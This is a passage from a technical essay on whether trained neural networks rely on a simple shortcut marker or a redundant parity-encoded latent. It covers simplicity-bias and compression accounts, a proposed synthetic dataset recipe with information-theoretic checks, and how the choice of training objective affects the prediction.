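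To apply this to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent samples almost evenly from all the parameter settings that fit the training data. Under that assumption, the data eliminate every function that makes a training error and leave the relative odds of the others unchanged. If a rule that copies the marker and a rule that decodes a passage both fit perfectly, the odds between them after training are

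P(marker rule) / P(passage rule),

regardless of how many examples the network has seen.

We can roughly estimate these odds for the strings by treating the bound as an equality, setting a to 1, and counting the bits needed to specify each rule. The marker rule must specify one of 161 positions, which takes about 7 bits. A rule that decodes one passage must specify one of eight passages and five of its twenty positions, which takes about 17 bits. The passage rule therefore needs roughly 10 more bits, not counting those needed for the parity operation itself. This makes the odds in favour of the marker over any particular passage at least 770 to 1. Since any of the eight passages would do, the odds in favour of the marker over the whole group are about 96 to 1.

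More generally, if the string's length stays fixed and n of its passages encode the hidden bit, the odds against the latent are divided by n. This shifts the odds toward the latent by log₂ n bits, or 3 bits for eight copies and about 8 bits for 249. On this account, copy number should have a weak, gradual effect, with no special jump from one copy to two. A rule that decodes all eight passages and takes a majority vote needs about 111 bits, so a network that used the latent would probably decode just one passage and gain little robustness.

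A correlation between simplicity and probability does not show whether the bias causes trained networks to behave as they do. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the bias. In networks with tanh activations, which squash each unit's output smoothly between −1 and 1, the bias weakens as the random initial weights become more spread out. When the standard deviation of the weights is 1, the probability of a function with complexity K falls roughly as 2^(−K). The number of such functions grows as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

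When the standard deviation is 8, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But this bias is too weak to offset the enormous number of complex functions, so random networks nearly always compute complex ones. Mingard and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors. On simple targets, the strongly biased networks predicted the other 64 outputs much better. On very complex targets, both did poorly. The learned functions also followed the pattern that Bayes' rule predicts from random sampling.

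An experimenter could test this directly on the strings by increasing the spread of the initial weights in a tanh network while leaving the data unchanged. If the parameter-space account is right, the marker's advantage should shrink, although the network might still rely on the marker because the bias never disappears. The test uses tanh because Mingard and colleagues found that the bias barely changes with the initial weights in networks that use ReLU, an activation that replaces negative values with zero. That may be why Shah and colleagues saw no effect when they scaled the initial weights from a tenth to ten times their usual size.

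Scimeca, Oh and colleagues connected the parameter-space account to shortcuts in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021). They trained three types of network on pictures of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation all indicated the class equally well, then tested them on pictures in which these cues disagreed. All three types strongly favoured colour. To estimate the complexity of each cue, they looked for the smallest network of one family that could learn to classify the training pictures by that cue. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. A ResNet favoured the four cues in that same order.

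They also took networks that already classified by one cue, moved their parameters a chosen distance in a random direction, and retrained them on the pictures in which all the cues agreed. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large moves. Networks that had used other cues switched to colour more often as the distance grew. This fits the idea that solutions based on simple cues occupy more of the parameter space. But colour, like the grass behind the cows, is redundant as well as simple, so a natural-latent account would also predict this preference.

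### Training as compression

Another version of simplicity bias compares learning to compression. It uses the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, the principle is to choose the model that minimizes the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data with the model's help.

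Suppose one person has the strings and their labels, and another has only the strings. The first could send the labels using one bit each, or send a rule for computing them and any corrections it needs. A complicated rule is worth sending only if it avoids enough corrections, and the number it avoids grows with the number of labels.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that trained networks behave as if they minimised this total. For N training examples, the quantity to minimise is

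L(p) + N · E[D_KL(p* ‖ p)].

Here p is a candidate model, L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe it, and p* is the true distribution of the label given the input. The expected divergence is the average number of extra bits per example that the model needs because its predictions differ from p*. L(p) is fixed for a given model, while the total number of extra bits grows in proportion to the number of examples, N. As N increases, the model that minimizes the sum of the two therefore shifts from the one with the shortest description to the most accurate one.

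The point at which the preference switches follows from setting two totals equal. Let L_S and D_S be the model cost and the excess data cost per example for a model that uses the shortcut, and let L_Λ and D_Λ be the same quantities for a model that uses the latent. The totals are equal when

L_S + N D_S = L_Λ + N D_Λ,

which gives

N* = (L_Λ − L_S) / (D_S − D_Λ).

The switch point is the difference in the two models' description lengths divided by the difference in the bits per example they need to encode the labels. If each model makes the best possible use of its variable, the second difference equals the difference in mutual information, I(Λ;Y) − I(S;Y). A latent that takes more bits to describe can therefore overtake the shortcut only if it gives more information about the label.

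For example, suppose that the latent model costs 400 bits more than the marker model, and that the passages are always right. The switch point then depends on how often the marker is wrong:

| Marker errors | Extra bits per example | Switch point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.469 | About 850 examples |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | About 5,000 examples |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | About 35,000 examples |
| None | 0 | None |

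The compression account is closely related to the parameter-space account. An efficient code describes a function of probability P(f) in −log₂ P(f) bits, so with that code the shortest description of the data corresponds to the most probable function. The main practical difference is that Marty and colleagues let the number of bits needed to describe the model depend on the whole learning procedure, including the optimiser and anything the network has already learned.

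The experimenters tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether each digit was at least 5, and it could use three clues. One was the shape of the digit. Another was its colour, red or green, but the colours had opposite meanings in two groups of pictures. The third was a watermark, a random pattern of 32 pixels down the right edge, which revealed the group a picture belonged to and therefore how to interpret the colour. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorise them, so the experimenters could make this clue more complex by adding more patterns.

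They compared the clues in pairs. In one experiment, colour was right 75% of the time and shape was always right. As the theory predicts, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many. In another, colour alone was useless, shape was right 85% of the time, and the watermark and colour together were always right. Each group had fifty watermarks. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes, and on the watermark and colour together when there were enough examples.

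Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability of the clues and the number of watermarks. Across these configurations, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the trade-off the formula describes, but part of the agreement comes from how they estimated model cost. They trained a network on each clue alone and added up its excess errors, in bits, before it converged. "Simple" therefore means "learnable from few examples", which brings the theory close to kernel accounts, in which some features are inherently faster to learn. The correlation shows that learning speeds measured separately predict which clue a network will use when both are present, but not that networks favour short programs.

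The theory is also limited to comparing models that use entirely separate features. It predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks switched gradually and relied partly on each clue near the switch point. The benchmark also has no clue that is both complex and redundant. The colour is simple and visible throughout the digit, while the watermark is complex but confined to one column of pixels.

### The prediction for a single label

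In the basic version of the string experiment, the marker and the passages are both always right. Both excess data costs are zero, so the denominator of the formula is zero and there is no switch point. The total cost is L_S for the marker and L_Λ for the passages at every dataset size, so simplicity-bias accounts predict that the network learns the simpler variable however many examples it sees.

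The restriction to separate features is not a problem in this case. A model that combined the marker with the passages would take more bits to describe than one that only copied the marker, and it would not reduce the bits needed to encode the labels. If the marker is in fact the variable with the shorter description, partial reliance on the passages would therefore count against the compression account just as exclusive reliance would.

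The formula has no term for redundancy. When every passage is exact, the number of copies can affect the outcome only by changing L_Λ, for example by making the latent easier to learn. If extra copies reduced L_Λ below the corresponding value for the marker, the formula would favor the latent at every dataset size. If the passages were noisy, extra copies would also make the latent more accurate, but never more accurate than a perfect marker. The comparison changes when a network has to predict several targets, because one latent may serve them all and so spread L_Λ across them.

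The prediction also depends on the definition of simplicity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several that researchers have used, including the number of linear pieces in a decision boundary, low frequency and low Kolmogorov complexity. The choice hardly affects the direction of the prediction, because copying one bit is simpler than computing the parity of five bits by any of these measures. But the measures can differ widely on how much simpler it is, and that difference in simplicity determines where the switch occurs when the marker is imperfect.

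One of Shah and colleagues' experiments suggests that networks may keep using a shortcut for longer than an ideal compressor would. They made the linear feature uninformative in 10% of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, and left the seven-band slabs perfectly predictive. They trained fully connected networks on 40,000 examples and searched 180 combinations of training settings for each size of network. The best networks still relied only on the linear feature.

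By the compression formula, this choice uses an extra 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits in total. Specifying a slab's six thresholds to reasonable precision takes perhaps 60 bits, so an ideal compressor would have switched to a slab after roughly 600 examples. The networks instead got at least 98% of the training labels right but only about 95% of the test labels, which indicates that they memorised many of the ambiguous examples.

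The compression account is consistent with this result if encoding a slab, measured by how the network learns it, takes more than 4,000 bits. This is possible, because a network that did no better than chance on its first 4,000 examples would already have used that many. The result is harder to reconcile with the parameter-space account. A linear rule with thousands of memorised exceptions is a much more complex function than a slab, so a method that sampled evenly from all the parameter settings that fit the data should have found the slab. Gradient descent probably does not sample evenly here. It learns the linear feature early, and the few remaining errors may be too weak a signal to learn a slab from.

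A network's starting weights can also affect which features it relies on. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, because the network has already learned part of the structure. Shah and colleagues had earlier trained networks on slabs alone before adding the linear feature. Networks that started with the fully trained weights continued to use the slabs, but came to rely on the linear feature as well. Those that started with a blend of these weights and an equal or greater share of random ones ended up relying on the linear feature alone. Once an equally predictive shortcut appears, a network may therefore rely less on a latent it has already learned.

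## Building data that contain both variables

In the strings described so far, the marker, the hidden bit and the label always agree during training. A better dataset lets them differ while keeping the shortcut and the latent equally accurate. The recipe below is new, not a published benchmark, although it uses parts of existing data generators.

### The recipe

Each input has 161 bits: one bit for the shortcut and eight chunks of twenty bits. Before producing any examples, choose four positions at random in each chunk and keep them fixed from then on. There are 4,845 ways to choose four positions out of twenty. Each chunk gets its own choice, so a network that has learned to decode one chunk still has to find the right positions in the others. Then, for every example:

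1. Flip a fair coin to set the target Y to 0 or 1.
2. Set the latent Λ equal to Y with probability 0.9, and to the opposite value otherwise.
3. Set the shortcut S in the same way but with a separate random draw, so that its errors are independent of the errors in Λ.
4. In each chunk, fill three of the four chosen positions with coin flips. Set the fourth so that the four bits contain an odd number of ones if Λ is 1, and an even number if Λ is 0.
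5. Fill the other sixteen positions in each chunk with coin flips.
6. Write S as the first bit of the input.

The network receives the 161 bits and learns to predict Y. Nobody tells it the value of Λ.

Suppose that in one example Y and Λ are both 1 and S is wrong, so the input begins with 0. If the three coin flips in the first chunk are 0, 1 and 1, the fourth bit has to be 1 to make the number of ones odd. If the flips in the second chunk are 1, 0 and 0, the number of ones is already odd, so the fourth bit is 0 and the two chunks encode the same value in different patterns.

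The closest published generator, from *Sometimes less is more*, places several parity features side by side. It draws the label first, then gives each feature a string whose parity equals the label. To make a feature unreliable, it flips one relevant bit in a fixed share of examples, separately for each feature. If eight chunks were built this way, each right 90% of the time, their errors would be independent, and a majority vote would be right about 99.7% of the time. The latent would then beat the shortcut simply by being more accurate.

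The recipe avoids this by putting the error into Λ before writing Λ into the chunks. All eight chunks are then right or wrong together, so decoding all eight gives the same answer as decoding one. The latent is right 90% of the time whether the copy number is one or eight, so an experimenter can vary redundancy without changing predictivity.

Networks can learn latents of this kind. In one experiment from *Sometimes less is more*, fully connected networks and transformers learned a four-bit parity that was right 85% of the time, using 80,000 training examples whose inputs had 14 to 20 informative or random bits. A 161-bit input requires a longer search, so it is worth first confirming that the chosen network can learn the chunks when S is a coin flip.

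### Checking the conditions

The latent Λ is an exact natural latent over the eight chunks. The parity of the four chosen bits in any chunk gives Λ, so H(Λ|Xᵢ) = 0 for every chunk and the redundancy condition holds. Once Λ is known, the remaining randomness in each chunk comes from separate coin flips, so the chunks are independent given Λ and the mediation condition holds too.

Mediation depends on drawing new random bits for every chunk. If the input instead repeated the same twenty bits eight times, each copy would still determine Λ, but it would also reveal the nineteen bits of randomness in every other copy, so the natural latent would be the whole twenty-bit chunk.

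Neither S nor Y is a natural latent over the chunks. S and Λ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so they disagree 18% of the time. Someone who knows S is therefore still uncertain about Λ by

H(Λ|S) = −0.18 log₂ 0.18 − 0.82 log₂ 0.82 ≈ 0.680 bits.

Any two chunks still share those 0.680 bits given S, and 0.469 bits given Y, so neither variable makes them independent. This is an advantage over the original strings, in which the label was the natural latent.

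The result also depends on whether S counts as a chunk. If S is counted as the ninth chunk, mediation still holds, because the errors in S are independent of the random bits in the other chunks. Strong redundancy fails, because S alone leaves 0.680 bits of Λ undetermined. Weak redundancy holds, because leaving out any one of the nine chunks still leaves at least seven parity chunks, each of which determines Λ exactly.

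An experimenter should therefore say which parts of the input count as chunks and which definition of redundancy applies. Wentworth and Lorell advise grouping variables into larger chunks, which is one way to include S and keep strong redundancy. If S and the first parity chunk form one chunk of 21 bits, each of the eight chunks again determines Λ.

### Agreement and disagreement both cause problems

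Without the errors, S becomes one more copy of Λ during training, as in the original strings, and the theory of natural latents gives no basis for preferring one to the other.

Griffith and Koch (2012) describe a small example of the same effect in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*. Their target is the exclusive-or of two input bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither input alone gives any information about the target, but the two together determine it. Griffith and Koch then add a third input that always equals the target. This single bit now provides all the information that the pair did, so they count the pair's contribution as redundant. A marker that always matches the chunks has the same effect on parity.

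Another problem arises if the errors in S and Λ differ, as they do in the recipe. Networks that learn to classify usually minimise log loss, the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The lowest log loss a network can reach from a set of variables equals the uncertainty about Y that remains once those variables are known, which is 0.469 bits for S alone or Λ alone.

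Someone who knows both variables can do better. In the 82% of examples where S and Λ agree, they are right with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 98.8%, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. In the other 18%, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which leaves a full bit. The average is

0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 ≈ 0.258 bits.

Accuracy stays at 0.90, because agreement between the variables raises confidence without changing the answer, and when they disagree, either guess is right half the time. Training therefore rewards a network for using both variables, although its accuracy would not show whether it does. If the network partly uses the chunks, this may be because they reduce its loss rather than because of redundancy.

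Lower error rates shrink the reward for combining the variables but also make them harder to tell apart:

| Error rate of each variable | How often S and Λ disagree | Bits of Λ that S leaves undetermined | Best log loss from one variable | Best log loss from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 0.140 | 0.081 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 0.453 | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| 0.10 | 18% | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.258 |
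| 0.20 | 32% | 0.904 | 0.722 | 0.540 |

No choice of error rates removes both problems as long as S and Λ each predict Y better than chance and sometimes disagree. When Λ is 1 and S is 0, Y is probably 1 given Λ alone but probably 0 given S alone. Knowing both variables must change at least one of these probabilities, so at least one variable adds information about Y that the other lacks. If the variables are equally accurate, as in the recipe, each adds information to the other.

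### A remedy for each case

When S and Λ always agree, adding a few examples where they disagree to the training data is enough to separate them. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on strings with a "core" parity that always gave the label and a simpler parity that usually agreed with it. Even when the two agreed in 99% of examples, a network with an unlimited supply of new strings eventually learned the core parity perfectly. Training time hardly depended on the rate of agreement until that rate passed a threshold, then rose steeply.

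Their analysis helps to explain why perfect agreement is a special case. Once a network makes the best possible use of the simpler feature, the training signal for the core feature shrinks by a factor of

4a(1 − a),

where a is the share of examples in which the two features agree. At 90% agreement the signal is 36% of its original strength, and at 99% it is about 4%. At 100% it disappears.

In the data of Qiu and colleagues, however, the label followed the core parity whenever the two features disagreed, so a network may have learned the core parity simply because it predicted the label more accurately. To separate the variables without favouring either, one can run the recipe with independent errors of 1%. When S and Λ disagree, the label then follows each of them equally often. S leaves 0.140 bits of Λ undetermined, so the two are distinguishable under the theory, and using both instead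 of one saves only 0.06 bits per example.

Some experimenters will want to keep the agreement perfect, because simplicity-bias accounts make their firmest prediction in that case. They can still test whether a network reads the shared bit from the marker or from the chunks, but they cannot describe the result as a preference for one variable over another, because the training data contain only one variable.

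If the errors differ, the remedy is to make one variable a degraded copy of the other. For example, when Λ is right 90% of the time and S is a copy of Λ with 2% of its values flipped, S is right 88.4% of the time. Because S depends on Y only through Λ, it adds no information about Y once Λ is known. The best log loss from both variables is therefore 0.469 bits, the same as from Λ alone.

This gives Λ a small predictive advantage, since the best log loss from S alone is 0.518 bits. A second dataset should therefore reverse the roles, with S right 90% of the time and Λ a copy of S with 2% of its values flipped. The chunks encode whatever value Λ has, so Λ is an exact natural latent over them in both datasets. If a network relies on the same variable in both, a difference in predictivity can't explain why.

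*Sometimes less is more* uses a related method to stop networks from combining several weak features. It builds the data so that whenever a more accurate feature is wrong, every less accurate feature is wrong too. If Λ is right 90% of the time and S 88%, nesting the errors this way means that adding S to Λ never improves accuracy and reduces log loss by only about 0.003 bits. But nesting cannot work for two equally accurate variables, because their errors would have to fall on the same examples and the variables would always agree.

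Another option is to leave the independent errors in place and compare the network with an ideal predictor. Hermann and colleagues did this for two correlated features, where even the best classifier should rely somewhat on the shortcut. They subtracted the ideal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's. In the recipe, the ideal predictor gives S and Λ equal weight and favors neither when they conflict, so a consistent preference on conflict examples must come from the network or its training.

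### Does redundancy miss information that parts carry together?

Much useful information is synergistic: several parts carry it together, although none carries it alone. A theory based only on what each part reveals would seem to miss such information. Parity is an extreme case because any three or fewer of the four relevant bits reveal nothing about Λ, so Λ is not redundant at all if the individual bits are the parts.

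In reply, *You can simply define redunds over collections of subsets*, a contribution to an online discussion of natural latents, proposes defining redundancy over groups of parts (a "redund" is a redundant variable). In the recipe, each set of four relevant bits forms a group. The latent is synergistic within each group. It is redundant across the eight groups because any one group gives 1 bit about Λ and all eight together still give 1 bit. The same contribution points out that groups may overlap. In weak redundancy, for example, each group contains every part but one.

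Information theorists described this combination well before the theory of natural latents. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced a way to divide the information that several sources give about a variable into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. With three or more sources, some parts are mixed. For example, sources 1 and 2 together might reveal something that sources 1 and 3 also reveal together. Williams and Beer call such parts redundancies between synergies.

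Their measure of redundancy is the smallest amount of information that any source gives about each value of the variable, averaged over the values. In the recipe, S gives 0.320 bits about Λ and each group of four bits gives 1 bit. By this measure, S and the eight groups share 0.320 bits, and the groups share another 0.680 bits that S lacks. If S always agreed with Λ, S and the groups would share the full 1 bit, and the groups would share nothing that S lacked.

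Researchers do not agree on how to make this division in general. Griffith and Koch criticise a synergy measure based on Williams and Beer's work. In their example, two independent inputs each specify a different bit of the target, but the measure assigns them one bit of synergy and one of redundancy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the many measures proposed since, and *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) reports further conflicts among the desired properties of such a measure.

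The reply does not depend on how that dispute ends, because the recipe needs only ordinary mutual information. The figures of 0.320 and 0.680 bits are I(S;Λ) and H(Λ|S).

The reply is weaker because someone has to choose the groups, as with chunks in general. The 160 bits in the chunks contain about 26 million possible groups of four, and only eight of them reveal Λ. Although an experimenter who built the data knows which eight, nobody knows the right groups in natural data, and the theory gives no efficient way to search for them.

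### Settings to vary

One recipe can produce a whole family of datasets:

| Setting | Starting value | What it controls | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy number (n) | 8 | Redundancy of the latent | Changes the input's length unless random chunks replace the missing copies |
| Relevant bits per chunk | 4 | Difficulty of decoding | Makes parity more sensitive to errors in single bits |
| Noise bits per chunk | 16 | Size of the search for relevant bits | Changes the input's length |
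| Noise per copy | 0 | How well each chunk determines the latent | Makes the latent's accuracy depend on n |
| Accuracy of Λ and of S | 0.9 each | Predictivity | Changes the reward for combining them |

Giving each unused chunk its own hidden bit, set by a separate coin flip, reduces the copy number without shortening the input. Such a chunk looks exactly like the others on its own, but it carries no information about Λ. The redundancy condition then applies only to the n chunks that encode the latent.

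Changing the same settings produces the other types of variable that a full comparison needs. One relevant bit per chunk makes the latent simple and redundant, while four relevant bits and a single copy make it complex and non-redundant. An experimenter can test each of these latents against the same marker.

Noise per copy needs the most care, because with noisy copies, adding more makes the latent more predictive as well as more redundant. If each chunk independently encodes the wrong value of Λ in 10% of examples, one chunk predicts Y with 82% accuracy, a majority vote of three with about 88%, and a vote of eight with nearly 90%. To keep the comparison fair, the experimenter would have to adjust the accuracy of S for each number of copies.

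Where the noise enters also matters. Flipping one relevant bit in 10% of the chunks makes the parity wrong in exactly 10% of them. If every bit instead has an independent 5% chance of flipping, the parity is wrong about 17% of the time with four relevant bits and 20% with five, because an error in any one of them reverses it. Changing the number of relevant bits to adjust the latent's difficulty would then also change its predictivity.

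Noise in individual bits may also change which function a network learns. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained networks on inputs with randomly flipped bits and tested whether they had learned the rule for clean inputs. Transformers succeeded on selected parity and majority functions, while LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, failed even with modest noise. But transformers usually failed on randomly chosen functions of a few bits. Peters and colleagues attribute this partly to simplicity bias. With noisy inputs, the function that predicts best is often smoother than the true rule, and transformers are biased towards it.

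### Alternatives to parity

Few natural variables are hidden as completely as a parity, so a result that holds only for parity would be of limited interest. Qiu and colleagues also used staircase functions, which a network can learn in steps. For bits written as +1 and −1, a staircase function of three bits depends on whether

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

is positive or negative. They consider its learning curves closer to those on real datasets. For a given number of bits, it is also much easier to learn than parity.

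The disadvantage of a staircase is that simple methods can recover part of its answer. In the three-bit version, the first bit alone matches the answer in three cases out of four. If eight chunks encoded the latent this way, a majority vote over the first relevant bit of each chunk would recover Λ about 93% of the time. Counting eight bits is far simpler than decoding a chunk, so redundancy would have made the latent simple. The same problem arises with majority functions and with any other encoding in which single bits are even slightly informative. With parity, a vote over single bits stays at chance however many copies there are.

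Staircases are still useful for testing how much a result depends on the training method. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) applies them to the dataset of Qiu and colleagues and compares two optimisers. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on the simple feature. Those trained with Adam, which scales the update for each weight separately, relied more on the complex feature and were more accurate on test data. Shah and colleagues had found that the optimiser made no difference, but every feature in their main datasets was perfectly predictive. In the Boolean data, only the complex feature is perfectly predictive, so an optimiser that leads the network to use it can improve accuracy.

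For continuous latents, Hermann and colleagues pass a variable through a random network of one or more tanh layers, which is harder to invert when it has more layers. An experimenter could give each chunk its own random network and its own noise. The redundancy condition would then hold only approximately, and the experimenter would have to estimate H(Λ|Xᵢ) because it would no longer follow from the construction.

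A generator with planted features is unsuitable if it places them directly in a network's representation, because its data then cannot show which features the network would learn in training. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), for example, produces artificial versions of a network's internal activity, for testing methods that try to recover features from it. Its data contain 16,384 known features, including correlated features and features that occur only when a more general one is present.

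### Looking for accidental shortcuts

In the recipe, the most likely source of easy cues that the designer did not intend is a biased random number. Suppose the three free bits in each chunk are each 1 only a quarter of the time. They contain an even number of ones in 56% of chunks, and in those chunks the fourth bit equals Λ. A majority vote over the fourth bits of all eight chunks would recover Λ about 63% of the time without any parity calculation. Testing one chunk at a time could easily miss a smaller bias, so the test should use all the chunks together.

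In a finite dataset, even random bits correlate slightly with the label by chance. With 10,000 examples, a random bit typically matches the label in 50% of them, give or take half a percentage point. The most extreme of 160 such bits will differ from 50% by about 1.5 points.

An experimenter can remove these single-bit cues by giving every example a twin in which all 160 chunk bits are flipped and Y, Λ and S stay the same. Every chunk bit is then 1 in exactly half the examples with each label. The twin still encodes the same value because flipping four bits does not change whether the number of ones is odd or even. Flipping five bits would make the twin encode the opposite value, which is a reason to use four relevant bits rather than the five in the original strings. Pairs of bits can still correlate with the label by chance, but these correlations are weaker in a larger dataset.

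A network might also memorise examples. In the recipe, the latent and the shortcut are each wrong 10% of the time, so a network can get a perfect training score only by memorising exceptions. *Sometimes less is more* found that fully connected networks often memorised examples when a parity feature was unreliable, and then did poorly on new strings. Generating new examples at every training step prevents memorisation.

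But using new examples also changes how quickly networks learn. In the same study, transformers trained for 10,000 steps reliably learned an error-free parity of eight of sixteen bits from 8,000 repeated examples. When every example was new, they failed on features longer than ten bits.

In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied why a network can learn in fewer steps from a smaller dataset. They trained a two-layer network to find a parity of six bits out of twenty, using the whole dataset at every step. It needed 1,500 steps with about 16,000 examples, and more than 2,000 steps with all of the roughly one million possible inputs. They trace the difference to chance imbalances in small samples, which make the second layer's weights grow faster and so speed up learning in the first layer. Starting with a small set of randomly labelled examples helped about as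 much as starting with correctly labelled ones. The advantage remained when they balanced the inputs so that no single bit correlated with the label.

Repeating a small dataset can therefore make the latent easier to learn without giving the network more information about it, and twins will not prevent this. Every condition should have the same number of distinct examples, and it is worth running the contest with both repeated and new data.

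The order of the bits can be another cue. A convolutional network, which detects patterns among neighbouring inputs, may benefit from having each chunk's bits together. One test is to shuffle the 161 positions once and use the same new order for every example. This leaves all the information quantities unchanged, provided that each chunk keeps the same bits. For a fully connected network with random initial weights, all orders are equivalent, so its results should not change beyond the usual variation between runs. If another architecture's results change by more than that, the layout affected what it learned.

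A final check replaces Y with a new coin flip, independent of both S and Λ, and leaves the rest of the recipe unchanged. No network should then predict the labels of new strings better than chance. If one does, the label must have leaked into the input by some other route, such as a sorting step that placed all the examples with label 1 first or a test set that reuses training strings.

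## Choosing what the network must predict

The parity recipe determines the network's input, but we could train the network to predict many things from it. The simplicity-bias and natural-latent accounts imply different outcomes for some of these training objectives and the same outcome for others.

The table compares five objectives on the same strings, which contain a marker S and eight chunks that encode the latent Λ. S and Λ each match the label Y with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. The middle column shows how many bits of log loss per string an ideal predictor would save by knowing Λ instead of S.

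| What the network predicts | Bits that Λ saves over S | Do the accounts disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| The label Y | 0 | Yes |
| Y and m extra targets equal to Λ | 0.680 × m | Only with few examples |
| A missing chunk, each bit separately | 0 | No test, since neither variable helps |
| A missing chunk, one bit after another | 0.680 | Only with few examples |
| Every bit of the string in order, then Y | 4.76 | Only with few examples |

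These savings exist only because S and Λ sometimes differ. If they always agreed, every figure in the middle column would be zero, and extra targets would not favor the chunks.

### One label or several

When the network must predict only a single label, choosing Λ over S saves nothing, so the compression account predicts that the network will start with the marker, which has the shorter description. The accounts' predictions differ most clearly under this objective.

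The disagreement still has a limit. Adding Λ to a model that already uses S saves 0.211 bits per example, because the two variables make different errors. If the latent takes 2,000 bits to describe (an illustrative figure), the total saving exceeds this after about 9,500 examples. With error rates of 1% instead of 10%, it takes about 33,000 examples.

Now give the network m extra targets, each equal to Λ, and add their log losses to the loss for Y. S leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty about each extra target, while Λ leaves none. If the latent model costs 2,000 bits more than the marker model, the switch-point formula gives

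N* = 2,000 / (0.680 × m).

The preference switches to the latent at about 2,940 examples with one extra target and about 370 with eight. Beyond that point, the compression and natural-latent accounts predict the same outcome, so finding that a network with eight such targets learns to decode the chunks would not distinguish between them.

The saving grows with m because training scores each output separately, so eight identical targets have the same effect as one target whose loss counts eight times. Someone sending those targets to another person would instead send one and add that the rest are the same. Most real labels would be related to Λ without equalling it. If each extra target is a copy of Λ with its own 10% error rate, Λ saves only 0.333 bits per target, and eight such targets move the switch point to about 750 examples.

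Extra targets favour the latent Λ only if they follow it more closely than they follow the marker S. Eight more copies of the target Y would leave S and Λ equally useful, and eight copies of S would favour S.

An experimenter can separate the effects of usefulness and redundancy by varying the numbers of targets and chunks independently. The compression account predicts an effect of m even when only one chunk encodes Λ. If a network with eight targets learns the latent as readily from one chunk as from eight, usefulness alone can explain the result. If it needs eight chunks, the extra copies helped, though perhaps only by making the latent easier to find.

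The outputs also need separate tests. A network that has learned Λ for the extra targets can easily use it to predict Y too, but its best prediction of Y still combines Λ with S. Its predictions of Y on conflict examples may therefore appear to rely only partly on Λ, even if the network has learned Λ perfectly.

### Extra targets also speed up learning

The compression calculation shows which model is best for a given amount of data, but not how quickly training finds it. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives the exact speed for deep linear networks.

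They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate modes. Each mode links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the weights start from suitable small values, the network's version of a mode has a strength u that follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is proportional to u itself, so u stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly and levels off at s. From a small starting value ε, this takes a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). A mode that is twice as strong therefore takes about half as long to learn.

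To apply this to S and Λ, suppose the network receives S and an already decoded Λ as two uncorrelated inputs. One output equals S, and m others equal Λ. In the matrix of input-output correlations, the column for S has a single 1 and the column for Λ has m of them. Each mode's singular value is the length of its column, which is 1 for S and √m for Λ.

If both modes start at one millionth, S reaches half its final strength after about 6.9τ, while Λ does so after 3.6τ with four outputs and 2.6τ with eight. If S's correlation were instead r times as strong as Λ's correlation with each of its outputs, Λ would need more than r² outputs to overtake S.

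A narrow hidden layer makes the difference permanent. Saxe and colleagues show that a network with too few hidden units for all the modes learns only the strongest ones. With a single hidden unit and two or more outputs that depend on Λ, the network learns Λ and never learns the output that depends on S. This is a concrete version of the argument that a bottleneck favours natural latents, but the hidden unit carries Λ because several outputs depend on it, and would do so even if Λ appeared only once in the input.

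The calculation leaves out the hard part of the string task, because no deep linear network can compute a parity. The exact solution also assumes uncorrelated inputs, but S and Λ have a correlation of 0.64 in the recipe. In a simulation by Saxe and colleagues, a network with tanh units learned its modes at times similar to those of a linear network, though they expect the similarity to depend on the problem. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) reports that the ordering by singular value also holds empirically in nonlinear networks. It finds different dynamics in meta-learners, which are networks trained to solve new problems from few examples.

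### Predicting a missing chunk

The informal argument for natural latents applies best when a network predicts one part of its input from the rest. An experimenter could therefore remove the eighth chunk and train a network to predict it from S and the other seven. The seven chunks together give 1 bit of information about the missing one, and S gives 0.320 bits.

Whether the network can use that information depends on its decoder, the part that turns its internal representation into a prediction. Whatever the value of Λ, each bit of the missing chunk is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A decoder that gives a separate probability for each of the twenty bits can therefore do no better than 50% on any of them, and its log loss is 20 bits with or without Λ. Learning the latent doesn't lower this network's loss, so failing to learn it isn't evidence against the natural-latent account.

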